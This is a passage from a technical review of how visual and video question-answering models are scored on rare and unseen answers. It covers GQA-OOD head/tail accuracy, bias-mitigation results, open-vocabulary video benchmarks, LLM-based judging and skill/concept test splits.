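- Acc-all: 12/20 = 60 percent.
- Acc-head: 9/12 = 75 percent.
- Acc-tail: 3/8 = 37.5 percent.

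Kervadec and colleagues also report a relative gap,

Δ = (acc-head − acc-tail) / acc-tail,

which is 100 percent here, because the model is twice as accurate on the head as on the tail.

Lowering α narrows the tail. With α = 0.7, the cut-off is 3.5, which leaves yellow and blue in the tail and gives an acc-tail of 25 percent. With α = 0.5, only blue remains and acc-tail is zero. Kervadec and colleagues plot accuracy against α to show how a model does as the answers get rarer.

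Acc-tail counts every question equally, so more frequent answers still carry more weight within the tail. In the example, white is the answer to half of the tail questions. If the three tail colours counted equally, as in the normalized scores of TDIUC, the model would score 27.8 percent instead of 37.5.

The test groups are also small, averaging about six selected questions each. If rarity is judged from counts within the test set, an answer that appears once among six questions could still be common in the training data. The validation groups average 13 questions, so their rarity labels are more reliable.

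### Testing the metric on a model known to be biased

To check that acc-tail responds to bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained two versions of UpDn. One version learned from GQA's balanced training set and the other from the raw set, before smoothing. The raw set is ten times as large, so they divided it into ten parts and averaged the results. All scores are percentages on validation data:

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Tail (α = 1.2) | Narrower tail (α = 0.5) | Narrowest tail |
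|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60.7 | 45.4 | 33.8 | 24.6 |
| Raw | 59.8 | 41.9 | 29.5 | 18.3 |
| Relative difference | −1.4 | −7.7 | −12.9 | −25.7 |

The two models have nearly the same overall accuracy but clearly different acc-tail scores. The difference grows from 3.5 points on the ordinary tail to 6.3 on the narrowest. The relative differences exaggerate this growth, because the scores they are divided by shrink as the tail narrows.

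The experiment shows that acc-tail is sensitive to the answer frequencies in the training data, but not why the second model did worse. That model had less practice recognising rare answers, because they make up a smaller share of the raw data. It may also have guessed common answers more often. Either would lower acc-tail, but only guessing is the kind of bias the metric is supposed to detect.

### What the models of 2020 scored

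Kervadec and colleagues tested seven models on the test set. The question prior always gives the most common training answer for a broad type of question, and the LSTM is a network that reads only the question. BAN4 links words to objects in several steps, and MCAN does so with a Transformer, a network built from layers of attention. MMN assembles modules to suit the question. LXMERT is a Transformer pretrained on about 9 million pairs of images and text. Scores are in percent, and the gap in points is simply acc-head minus acc-tail:

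| | Acc-all | Acc-head | Acc-tail | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question prior | 21.6 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 6.3 | 35.4 |
| LSTM, question only | 30.7 | 34.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 | 45.0 |
| UpDn | 46.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| BAN4 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 47.2 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| MMN | 52.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 7.5 | 15.6 |
| LXMERT | 54.6 | 57.7 | 49.8 | 7.9 | 15.9 |

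Every model is less accurate on the tail. The two blind models have the largest relative gaps, which Kervadec and colleagues attribute to these models' complete reliance on the question. But the relative gap also depends on how accurate a model is. Although the question prior's gap is smaller than LXMERT's in percentage points, its relative gap is more than twice as large, mainly because its acc-tail is so low.

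Scoring the tail separately hardly changes the ranking. BAN4 and MCAN swap places, and the other five models keep their ranks. BAN4's lead over MCAN on the tail is 0.7 points, or about seven questions.

As α shrinks and the tail narrows to rarer answers, the accuracy curves fall steadily, ending about 30 points below overall accuracy. Kervadec and colleagues also measured head/tail confusion, the share of tail questions to which a model gives a head answer. For LXMERT, it rose from 25 percent at α = 1.2 to 42 percent at α = 0.3.

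### How much of the drop is due to rarity

Kervadec and colleagues report that LXMERT loses about 10 points in the out-of-distribution setting, scoring 59.6 percent on the whole GQA test and 49.8 percent on the tail of GQA-OOD. Part of that drop is not due to rare answers, since LXMERT scores only 57.7 percent on the head, where the answers are common.

The mix of questions is a likely reason. Questions with two possible answers are easy to balance, so fewer of them pass the entropy test. Open questions such as "What is the man on?" have many possible answers and pass more often, so they make up a larger share of GQA-OOD than of GQA. They are also harder, because a guess is less likely to be right than on a two-answer question, where it is right half the time.

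The 7.9-point gap between LXMERT's accuracy on frequent (head) and rare (tail) answers is the fairer measure of rarity's effect. Part of that gap could still come from question type, if open questions are more common in the tail than in the head. Separate head and tail scores for open and two-way questions would show whether it does.

With 1,063 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, acc-tail has a standard error of about 1.5 points. LXMERT's gap between head and tail accuracy is 7.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. BAN4's gap of 4.7 points is less certain. These calculations treat the questions as independent, but the tail questions share 330 images, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat larger.

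Comparisons between models are less reliable. MMN and LXMERT both score 59.6 percent on GQA, but MMN's acc-tail is 1.8 points lower, a difference of about 19 questions. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that MMN has more difficulty with infrequent answers. However, MMN's acc-head is also 2.2 points lower, and its relative gap between head and tail is slightly smaller than LXMERT's. MMN did worse on the selected questions in general, and these scores don't suggest a special weakness on rare answers.

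The validation tail has 17,163 questions, which brings the standard error down to about 0.4 points. Researchers who don't tune on that set could compare models on it much more reliably.

### Giving a model perfect sight

A model can miss a rare answer because it doesn't recognise what is in the image, or because it recognises the objects but still gives the usual answer. To separate these causes, Kervadec and colleagues built a model that receives GQA's annotations instead of a photograph, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. The annotations list every object's name, attributes and relations to other objects. They could test the model only on the validation set, because the test images lack these annotations.

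This model's accuracy and head/tail confusion both change little with how rare the answer is. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, using the same network design with perfect and with ordinary visual input. According to *Visual Question Answering: A Survey on Techniques and Common Trends in Recent Literature* (2023), accuracy with perfect input was close to 90 percent on common answers and around 80 percent on rare ones. With ordinary input, it was nearly 60 percent on common answers and about 22 percent on rare ones.

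So rare answers are not much harder to work out once a model has accurate information about what the image contains. Uncertainty about the image can account for most of the extra errors on rare answers, even in a model that uses the evidence sensibly. When a photograph is unclear, the common answer is often the better guess, as in the earlier example of frisbee and tennis, so such a model will get a blue rose wrong. If the model is given an annotation that labels the rose "blue", it doesn't need to rely on how common each colour is.

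A program generated GQA's questions and answers from the same kind of annotations that the perfect-sight model receives. When the question is about the colour of a rose, the input already includes the colour, so the model only needs to find it. High accuracy here shows that the model can use the question to find the right entry, but it is weaker evidence that the model can reason in any demanding sense.

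The two models also differ in training, since one learned from perfect input and may have learned better ways of handling questions as a result. A further experiment in the 2021 paper helps to separate this effect from that of better visual input. A perfect-sight model scored 91.5 percent on the GQA validation set. When the researchers gave such a model object names from an ordinary detector, without retraining it, it scored only 58.8 percent, below the normal model's 61.7 percent. What the perfect-sight model had learned about handling questions was of little use until it had been adapted to poor visual input.

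Kervadec, Jaunet and their colleagues then tried to transfer those habits. They trained a model on perfect input, used its parameters as the starting point for a normal model, and trained that one on ordinary visual input:

| | Acc-head | Acc-tail | GQA overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 49.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Started from perfect sight | 55.5 | 48.5 | 56.8 |
| Pretrained on images and text | 54.7 | 47.5 | 56.8 |
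| Both | 55.2 | 48.3 | 57.8 |

They describe the gain as particularly high on questions with rare answers and take this as a sign that the model learned to reason rather than rely on biases. But accuracy rose by 5.6 points on the tail and 6.0 on the head, so the transfer improved the model overall and left the gap between common and rare answers about the same. Ordinary pretraining also raised acc-tail by 4.6 points, and adding the transfer raised it by only 0.8 more, or about nine questions.

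On this evidence, errors on rare answers in models of that period came mostly from poor visual perception, and guessing common answers hid the problem. Better perception alone may not be enough, since *When Words Speak Louder than Images* found that strong expectations from language can override its benefit in newer models.

### Whether a correct rare answer is a sign of reasoning

Kervadec and colleagues argue that accuracy on rare answers is a better measure of reasoning than overall accuracy. They define reasoning in VQA as "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects" to answer a new question, a definition that excludes educated guesses.

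Reasoning cannot be observed directly, so each answer is labeled by a rule. A model is estimated to reason when it correctly gives a rare answer, and to be biased when it gives a frequent answer but the right one is rare. These labels use a stricter tail, with α below 0.7, and treat answers between 0.7 and 1.2 as borderline. By this rule, LXMERT is estimated to reason on 11.6 percent of the validation questions.

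The first label, "reasoning", has a redundant condition. When the model is correct, its answer is the right answer, so either both are rare or neither is. The label therefore means only that the model answered a tail question correctly, which acc-tail already measures.

Kervadec and colleagues found that LXMERT seems to reason on questions that ask it to verify something, choose between two options or combine two conditions. It was most prone to bias on open questions and comparisons. But the first three kinds have only two possible answers, so some of the apparent reasoning is probably luck. For "Is the shirt brown or blue?", one of their tail examples, guessing at random would give the rare answer "brown" half the time.

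The label for bias has the opposite problem. In another of their examples, the question is "What is the man on?" and the reference answer is "bridge". Two models answered "bike" and five "bicycle". If the man was riding across the bridge, those answers are fair, yet the rule could count them as bias. (The blind network answered "skateboard".)

In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) proposed a more direct test of whether a model used the right part of the image. The model answers each question three times: with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. Its answer counts as grounded if it stays the same when the irrelevant objects are removed and changes when the relevant ones are removed.

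Reich and Schultz (2024) applied this test to GQA-OOD in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. They trained each model five times and used only questions with annotations of the relevant objects. All figures except the last column are percentages of the questions in each row:

| | Correct | Correct and grounded | Correct but not grounded | Grounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
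| UpDn, head | 63.18 | 20.95 | 42.23 | 33% |
| UpDn, tail | 43.72 | 15.82 | 27.90 | 36% |
| LXMERT, head | 65.54 | 21.31 | 44.23 | 33% |
| LXMERT, tail | 47.09 | 16.06 | 31.03 | 34% |

About two thirds of the correct rare answers were not grounded. The grounded share of correct answers is almost the same in the tail as in the head, though it should be much higher in the tail if models could only reach rare answers by grounding them in the image. LXMERT leads UpDn by 3.4 points on the tail, and 3.1 of those points come from answers that were not grounded.

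The test probably understates grounding. A model asked whether a shirt is brown or blue must still answer when the shirt is removed, and it will often repeat its first answer by chance. The question then counts as ungrounded even if the model used the shirt to answer the first time. This affects head and tail questions alike, so it is unlikely to hide a large difference between them.

Reich and Schultz also argue that a proper out-of-distribution test should be impossible to pass without both grounding and reasoning. GQA-OOD doesn't meet that standard, so a higher acc-tail doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at either. Kervadec, Jaunet and their colleagues conceded in 2021 that they had no formal proof that their perfect-sight model reasons.

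### Bias reduction that lowered accuracy on rare answers

Methods that reduce language priors should help most with rare answers, since the prior always favours the common ones. Kervadec and colleagues tested this with UpDn and three methods developed on VQA-CP: RUBi, the bias product and the learned mixin, whose helpers are normally removed before the test. Scores are in percent:

| | VQA-CP v2 | GQA overall | Acc-head | Acc-tail | Relative gap |
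|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1 | 51.6 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| RUBi | 44.2 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| RUBi, helper kept in the test | 47.6 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 42.1 | 17.3 |
| Learned mixin | 52.0 | 39.7 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 11.5 |
| Bias product | 39.9 | 39.6 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 12.0 |

The learned mixin has the highest score on VQA-CP but is almost 10 points worse than plain UpDn on rare answers. RUBi also improves on VQA-CP and gets worse on rare answers. It matches plain UpDn on rare answers only when its question-only branch is kept at test time, which defeats the purpose of the method.

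A smaller relative gap is an improvement only if acc-tail does not fall. The learned mixin has the smallest gap because it lowered accuracy on frequent answers even more than on rare ones. Bias reduction also flattened the curves by lowering accuracy on common answers, while accuracy on the rarest stayed about the same.

The comparison is flawed because it mixes two versions of the learned mixin. Kervadec and colleagues left out the method's extra penalty on GQA because they got better results without it, but 52.0 is roughly what the version with the penalty scores on VQA-CP. The reversal remains, though, because the learned mixin scores far above UpDn on VQA-CP even without the penalty.

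The helper's setup on GQA may explain much of the damage. For the bias product, the helper used the answer frequencies of each question group. GQA's training data has about 920,000 questions in about 133,000 groups, an average of seven per group. When a group has only one question, its frequency table gives the right answer a probability of 1, and the main model has nothing left to learn from that question. The helper was meant to capture crude patterns in the answers, but with groups this small it can end up memorising much of the training data.

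Later experiments support this explanation. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, trained UpDn with several methods and varied what they told each method about the bias. Their score is the plain average of acc-head and acc-tail, and the unmodified model got 44.8 percent:

| Method | Head or tail (2 groups) | Broad question type (115) | Question group (133,328) |
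|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting small groups | 43.3 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| Group DRO, which focuses on the worst group | 46.9 | 10.8 | 19.4 |
| RUBi | 44.1 | 5.6 | 22.6 |
| IRMv1, which seeks features that work in every group | 47.2 | 40.4 | 33.8 |

The methods roughly matched or slightly beat the unmodified model with only two groups, but all of them did much worse with many groups. RUBi's 5.6 percent with 115 groups shows that tiny groups don't fully explain the drop.

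The two best results also depend on labeling each training question as head or tail, the same distinction that GQA-OOD uses for scoring. Spectral decoupling, which discourages extreme confidence and needs no group labels, reached 46.9. Shrestha and colleagues ran each model on GQA-OOD only once, so gains of about 2 points are tentative.

How much RUBi loses depends on the implementation. In *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021), a version of RUBi whose helper sees only the question scored 41.7 percent on the tail, 1 point below UpDn's 42.7. Kervadec and colleagues had found a loss of 6.4 points. Spectral decoupling reached 44.5 percent, and the best version of the paper's own method reached 44.7. The paper attributes the weak results of earlier methods partly to GQA's training set, which is already balanced and so has no single obvious bias to remove.

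*Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) also found that RUBi, CSS, and the learned mixin with its penalty did worse than UpDn on GQA-OOD, though all three beat it elsewhere. There is therefore good evidence that the ranking reverses on GQA-OOD, but not for the size of the reversal. Several later methods raised acc-tail, but by about the standard error of the test.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

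Researchers still use GQA-OOD, though not always for its original purpose. *OAD-Promoter* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes images in words and has a language model answer from the descriptions. The paper compares this system on GQA-OOD with GRACE, an earlier system of the same kind. With three language models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaMA2 and GPT-4), the two systems score between 48.9 and 50.2 percent.

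Each result is a single overall figure, so a reader can't tell how the systems did on rare answers. Xu and colleagues report the best accuracy, 50.21 percent, with GPT-4, while the best GRACE result is 50.20 percent. On the test set of 2,796 questions, that difference of 0.01 points is less than one question.

Their paper also contains a newer example of the reversal. Prophet, another system that answers through a language model, scored 53.4 percent on VQA-CP and 61.1 percent on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. Adding the learned mixin and CSS raised its VQA-CP score to 55.3 percent but lowered its OK-VQA score to 57.3 percent.

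Zhao and Jiang used GQA-OOD in 2026, but they studied models trained on the biased data. No one appears to have published separate head and tail scores for current leading models, so the gaps reported here are for models from around 2020.

GQA-OOD scores need careful interpretation for newer models, because the benchmark's head and tail reflect answer frequencies in GQA, which may not match those in the web data these models learn from. Answers that are rare in the real world, such as a blue rose, should remain a useful test, but answers that are rare only because of how GQA's engine chose its questions may be familiar to these models. A model that writes its own answers would also lose marks for "bike" where the reference is "bicycle", so the scoring would have to accept synonyms before a low acc-tail could count as evidence of bias.

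## Open-vocabulary video question answering: counting rare and unseen answers

A score for rare answers is of little use if a system cannot give them. Many video systems kept the fixed answer list of early image systems, so they could not give any answer outside it. In *Open-vocabulary Video Question Answering*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2023) pointed out that overall accuracy hides this limitation, and built a benchmark that tests systems on rare and unseen answers.

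The list typically held the 1,000 most common training answers. In MSRVTT-QA, a set of questions about short web videos, these made up 17.8 percent of the distinct answers but covered 90.2 percent of the samples. A system limited to this list gets every question whose answer is not on it wrong, whatever it recognises in the video.

That lowers overall accuracy by at most about 10 points, and by much less in practice. FrozenBiLM, the strongest model in the comparison, correctly answered only 11.4 percent of questions with rare answers once it could give those answers. At that rate, a tenth of the questions adds only about one point to overall accuracy. Developers therefore had little reason to drop the list, and *Admitting Ignorance Helps the Video Question Answering Models to Answer* (2025) still defines open-ended video question answering as a choice from an answer pool.

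### Four frequency bands and a mean over answers

Ko and colleagues sorted the answers in four video datasets by the number of training examples that have each answer:

| Band | Training examples | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | TGIF-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Over 100 | 41 | 205 | 38 | 26 |
| Common | 11 to 100 | 333 | 937 | 210 | 275 |
| Rare | 1 to 10 | 1,478 | 2,858 | 1,292 | 1,353 |
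| Unseen | None | 391 | 1,632 | 206 | 1,378 |
| All distinct answers | | 2,243 | 5,632 | 1,746 | 3,032 |

Unlike GQA-OOD, this method ignores the context of the question, so "red" belongs to the same band for a rose and a violet.

Ko and colleagues report accuracy for each band, overall accuracy, and mean accuracy, which weights every distinct answer equally. N-MPT takes the same average within each question type rather than over the whole test.

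### Before and after the list was opened

A closed model has one output for each answer on a fixed list. An open model converts each candidate answer into a list of numbers, converts the video and question together into another, and picks the candidate whose numbers match best, so researchers can add candidates that never occurred in training. JustAsk already compared answers this way and mainly needed new candidates, while the other three models needed a new output stage.

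These are the results on MSRVTT-QA, in percent:

| | Base | Common | Rare | Unseen | Overall | Mean over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-one, closed | 50.4 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 3.9 |
| All-in-one, open | 49.8 | 14.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 4.7 |
| JustAsk, closed | 51.7 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 7.0 |
| JustAsk, open | 51.5 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 41.8 | 7.6 |
| VIOLET, closed | 55.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 1.4 |
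| VIOLET, open | 53.8 | 14.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 4.5 |
| FrozenBiLM, closed | 57.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 6.7 |
| FrozenBiLM, open | 55.8 | 26.4 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 46.7 | 12.1 |

The open FrozenBiLM here does not include the network Ko and colleagues proposed, which blends each answer's embedding with those of similar words. Adding that network raised accuracy on unseen answers by another 0.8 to 2.6 points, depending on the dataset.

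Opening FrozenBiLM's answer list nearly doubled its mean accuracy but changed its overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The closed models also rank differently on the two measures. VIOLET beats All-in-one on overall accuracy but has the lowest mean accuracy of the four, and JustAsk trails FrozenBiLM by 4.8 points overall but has a slightly higher mean. Part of JustAsk's advantage in mean accuracy comes from its longer list of 4,000 answers. FrozenBiLM scored zero on rare answers, which suggests that its list left them out.

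On the other datasets, mean accuracy rose in every case, but overall accuracy did not (closed → open, in percent):

| | MSVD-QA, overall | MSVD-QA, mean | TGIF-QA, overall | TGIF-QA, mean | ActivityNet-QA, overall | ActivityNet-QA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-one | 42.8 → 43.8 | 7.9 → 9.4 | 65.6 → 66.0 | 10.1 → 13.2 | 39.5 → 40.2 | 5.3 → 6.8 |
| JustAsk | 47.5 → 47.7 | 12.6 → 14.5 | 56.9 → 57.4 | 11.7 → 14.4 | 39.0 → 40.0 | 8.2 → 11.5 |
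| VIOLET | 43.6 → 49.5 | 2.7 → 10.7 | 68.0 → 65.3 | 4.5 → 14.3 | 37.6 → 39.7 | 3.7 → 6.1 |
| FrozenBiLM | 54.9 → 55.4 | 17.2 → 20.8 | 68.6 → 68.9 | 23.5 → 30.1 | 43.5 → 43.2 | 7.9 → 10.4 |

Overall accuracy and the mean diverge most for VIOLET on TGIF-QA, a dataset of questions about animated GIFs. Accuracy on base answers fell from 89.0 to 77.3 percent, while accuracy on common answers rose from 14.3 to 38.9 percent and on rare answers from 0 to 10.8 percent. The change tripled the mean, but someone choosing a model by overall accuracy would reject it.

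VIOLET's fixed answer list doesn't fully explain its earlier zero on rare answers, because its list for TGIF-QA held all 1,540 answers in the training data, including the rare ones. Its gains after the change therefore come mostly from the new output stage rather than from access to unseen answers, on which it scored at most 2.0 percent. All-in-one never exceeded 0.5 percent on unseen answers. JustAsk scored higher, at 2.6 to 9.8 percent, as did FrozenBiLM, at 4.2 to 18.7 percent. Ko and colleagues connect these higher scores with the pretrained language models that both systems contain.

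Opening the answer list can also lower overall accuracy considerably. Ko and colleagues tested JustAsk on ActivityNet-QA without first training it on that dataset. With the open list, the model gave fewer correct answers but a wider range of them, so overall accuracy fell from 12.3 to 9.4 percent while the mean rose from 2.8 to 6.3.

The paper's appendix adds a third measure, the gap between accuracy on base answers and accuracy on all others. For VIOLET on TGIF-QA, this gap shrank from 77.9 to 49.2 points, but 11.7 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on base answers. Like GQA-OOD's relative gap, the measure can improve because a model gets more base questions wrong.

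### How much a single question can weigh

On MSRVTT-QA, 205 of the 4,173 answers in the test are base answers, so they carry 5 percent of the weight in mean accuracy, which counts each answer equally. They carry about three quarters of the weight in overall accuracy, which counts each question equally. This share can be estimated from VIOLET's closed-vocabulary results. The model was right almost only on base answers, so its overall accuracy of 40.9 percent and base accuracy of 55.0 percent imply that about 74 percent of the test questions have base answers. A question whose answer occurs only once in the test counts as much towards mean accuracy as about 260 questions with a typical base answer.

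The mean also reflects skew inside the bands, which band accuracy misses because it counts every question equally. Even if all of VIOLET's 1.4 percent came from base answers, its average over those answers would be at most about 30 percent. It got 55 percent of base questions right because it did best on the most common base answers.

This weighting is extreme in ActivityNet-QA, where 1,378 of the 2,103 test answers are unseen and so determine 66 percent of the mean. Judging from the published scores, only around 1,500 of the 8,000 test questions have unseen answers, so most of these answers have a single question and score either 0 or 100 percent. The open JustAsk leads the open FrozenBiLM by 1.1 points on this mean, equivalent to 23 such questions, but trails it by 3.2 points in overall accuracy. Small samples make the lead unreliable, as they did for TDIUC's smallest question type.

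An answer can be rare because the thing is rare, like a chinchilla, or because an annotator chose an unusual phrase, like "double fold eyelids". Mean accuracy gives both the same weight. (Scoring by concept, discussed in the next section, groups questions by what they are about instead.)

### An open vocabulary that is still a list

In the test, the open models choose from the answers that occur in the test set, including unseen ones, rather than writing their own. For MSVD-QA that is 1,200 candidates, fewer than the 1,852 available to the closed JustAsk. The new list adds 391 unseen answers but also removes 1,043 training answers that are never correct in the test set. Some of the gain may come from this narrowing, which no deployed system could use.

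The eyelid phrase comes from one of Ko and colleagues' success cases. Asked whether a person had "a single eyelid or a double eyelid", the closed FrozenBiLM answered "yes", while their full model answered "double fold eyelids". The full model only had to select that phrase from 2,103 candidates. A person would more likely say "double", which exact matching would reject.

Generating an answer as free text is much harder than choosing one from a limited vocabulary. *Video Question Answering with Iterative Video-Text Co-Tokenization* (2022) tested one model both ways. The model scored 33.7 percent on MSRVTT-QA and 32.5 percent on MSVD-QA when it could choose freely from 32,000 word pieces, and 45.7 and 48.6 percent when it was restricted to a vocabulary of 4,000. Part of the gain comes from better guessing and part from better luck in matching the reference wording, and exact matching cannot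 separate the two.

### Synonyms and answers that are more specific

Suppose the reference answer is "sofa" for 90 questions and "couch" for 10, and a model always answers "sofa". Every answer is right, but exact matching gives the model 90 percent overall and only 50 percent averaged over the two answers, because the average treats the less common synonym as a separate class. Video benchmarks are especially prone to this problem. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ranking Distillation for Open-Ended Video Question Answering with Insufficient Labels* that these benchmarks usually record one answer per question, so other valid answers count as wrong. The VQA score can reduce the problem because it compares each answer with answers from ten people.

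Differences in level of detail cause a similar problem. According to Ko and colleagues, most unseen answers in the three datasets other than ActivityNet-QA are more specific versions of base and common answers. Asked what a boy in a video was doing, their model answered "golf", and asked what was hopping on rocks, it answered "chinchilla". Both were correct, but the reference answers were "play" and "animal". A model that learns to use rarer words can therefore lose accuracy on base answers even when its answers are correct.

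One remedy is to accept a set of alternatives for each reference answer. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) built such sets for GQA from dictionaries of related words and from language models. The set for "batter" includes "batsman" but also "player", and the set for "women" includes "people". Sets this broad reward vague answers, which defeats the purpose of scoring rare ones.

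*Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du et al., 2025) instead places answers in a hierarchy and scores their correctness and specificity separately. "Conifer" for a Norway spruce is then correct but incomplete. This would distinguish a model that can identify a chinchilla from one that can only call it an animal, provided the answers fit into a hierarchy. Species names do, but phrases such as "making cocktails" fit less easily.

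### When another model marks the answers

Current models write free text, and *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that using a language model to judge it has become standard for open-ended video benchmarks. For ActivityNet-QA, the judge compares the model's answer with the reference and returns "yes" or "no" and a score from 0 to 5. *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure and still uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge.

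Accuracy per answer can still be computed when a judge grades the responses, by grouping questions by their reference answer and averaging the judge's verdicts within each group. A judge that accepts "couch" for "sofa" also removes the penalty for synonyms. But questions whose reference answer is "couch" remain in a separate group from those whose reference answer is "sofa", so the same object counts twice in the mean unless the groups are merged first. Answers also can no longer be called "unseen" when the model was trained on much of the web.

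Judges can be about as consistent as people. On surgical videos, *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026) found that its judge agreed with two human raters on 90.7 and 92.7 percent of answers, and the raters agreed with each other on 91.8 percent. The larger problem for per-answer scores is that judges' errors are unevenly distributed. In *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory, the judge credited wrong answers on 5.4 percent of items overall but on 12.6 percent of questions about the order of events. *CycliST* (2025) reports that synonyms lowered agreement for attributes to 92.6 percent.

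Even a judge that accepts wrong answers at the same rate in every band distorts the comparison between bands. If a judge accepted one wrong answer in twenty, the open FrozenBiLM's accuracy on MSRVTT-QA would rise from 55.8 to 58.0 percent on base answers and from 5.8 to 10.5 percent on unseen ones. The unseen score almost doubles because the model gets nearly all of those questions wrong, which leaves more wrong answers for the judge to accept. For a similar reason, *Moment-Video* (2026) notes that raw agreement can mislead when most answers are incorrect. A benchmark that averages over answers therefore needs its judge checked separately on rare answers.

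The judge must also decide how specific an answer has to be. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) divides answers to text questions into eight classes, including partial answers, correct answers with valid extra detail and correct answers with a false addition. A yes/no verdict hides these differences. If the reference is "chinchilla" and the judge accepts "animal", a model that never names a species can score well on rare animals. Judges have also differed on answers with more detail than the reference. *Beyond Raw Videos* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 sometimes penalised them, whereas GPT-4 tended to score them highly, and that switching judges could change the ranking of models.

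Different versions of one judge can disagree by more than the effects that Ko and colleagues measured. Wu (2024), in *FreeVA*, had three versions of GPT-3.5 mark the same model on three of the same datasets (accuracy in percent):

| Judge | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 82.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 51.6 |

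The 14-point range on MSRVTT-QA is much larger than the biggest gain there from opening the list, which was 1.5 points. Old scores can also become impossible to reproduce. *Enhancing Video Large Language Models with Structured Multi-Video Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) had to re-mark ActivityNet-QA results with an open model, Qwen3-235B, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original judge. A fixed open model solves that problem, but scores still depend on which model is chosen. *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025) reports that people accepted 64 percent of 300 GPT-4o answers, while three open judges accepted 57, 59 and 68 percent of the same answers.

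A yes/no verdict doesn't record which answer the model gave, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether the model replaced rare answers with common ones. To find out, they have to map each piece of text to an answer class, and how they do this can affect the scores. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the models were given the full list of classes and scored by exact text matching, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4 percent and InternVL3.5 scored 64.1 percent. Mapping answers that were not on the list to the nearest class name raised LLaVA-OneVision to 52.7 percent and left InternVL3.5 almost unchanged at 64.3 percent. When the models named the object without seeing a list and the researchers mapped every answer, LLaVA-OneVision scored higher, at 62.0 percent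 to InternVL3.5's 59.2 percent.

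## Held-out and rare concepts: scoring by what the question is about

"How many zebras are there?" is a counting question with a number as its answer, so neither its question type nor its answer class shows that it is about zebras. The answer class is "zebra" only when the question asks what the animal is.

Scoring by concept means sorting questions by what they are about. GQA's question groups combine a question type with a subject, but GQA-OOD uses them to decide which answers are rare, not to score each subject.

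### Separating skills from concepts

Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering*, treat a question as a skill applied to one or more concepts. In the zebra question, the skill is counting and the concept is "zebra". They list ten skills, including naming colours, recognising actions, reading text and comparing things. The list is based partly on 400 VQA questions they labelled by hand. Reading and comparison made up about 6 percent of those questions, and TDIUC has no question type for either.

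VQA-CP groups questions by their opening words, which are a poor guide to the skill a question tests. "Is the dog waiting?" and "Is the sky blue?" both begin with "Is the", but the first requires recognising an action and the second a colour.

Whitehead and colleagues built their tests from VQA v2:

1. Software reduced words to their dictionary form and collected frequent nouns as concepts. For their own training method, they took the 400 most frequent and dropped those that an image can't show, such as "time".
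2. Templates such as "How many ..." identified the skill, and a further check confirmed that the answer fitted the template.
3. They selected concepts, and combinations of a skill and a concept, with at least 400 training questions and 200 test questions. To reach these numbers, they merged some concepts into groups. The "animals" group, for example, contains nine species.
4. They removed the answers to the selected questions from the training data and tested models on matching questions from the validation set.

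In the first setting, a skill and a concept are both familiar but their combination is new. A model might learn from answered questions about the colour of giraffes and the number of chairs, but none about the number of giraffes. The second setting removes the answers to all questions that mention a concept but keeps the questions and images.

The table averages the published scores within each skill. XNM and StackNMN split a question into steps, X-Att has the design of LXMERT without its pretraining, and X-BERT and the base model are other Transformers. Scores are in percent:

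| | Counting (4 combinations) | Colour (2) | Subcategory (1) | All 7 combinations | 10 new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNM | 50.2 | 71.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 56.4 |
| StackNMN | 50.2 | 72.9 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 57.5 |
| X-Att | 54.6 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 50.8 |
| X-BERT | 54.3 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 48.5 |
| Base model | 58.0 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 57.8 |
| Base model with extra training | 59.5 | 75.6 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 59.8 |

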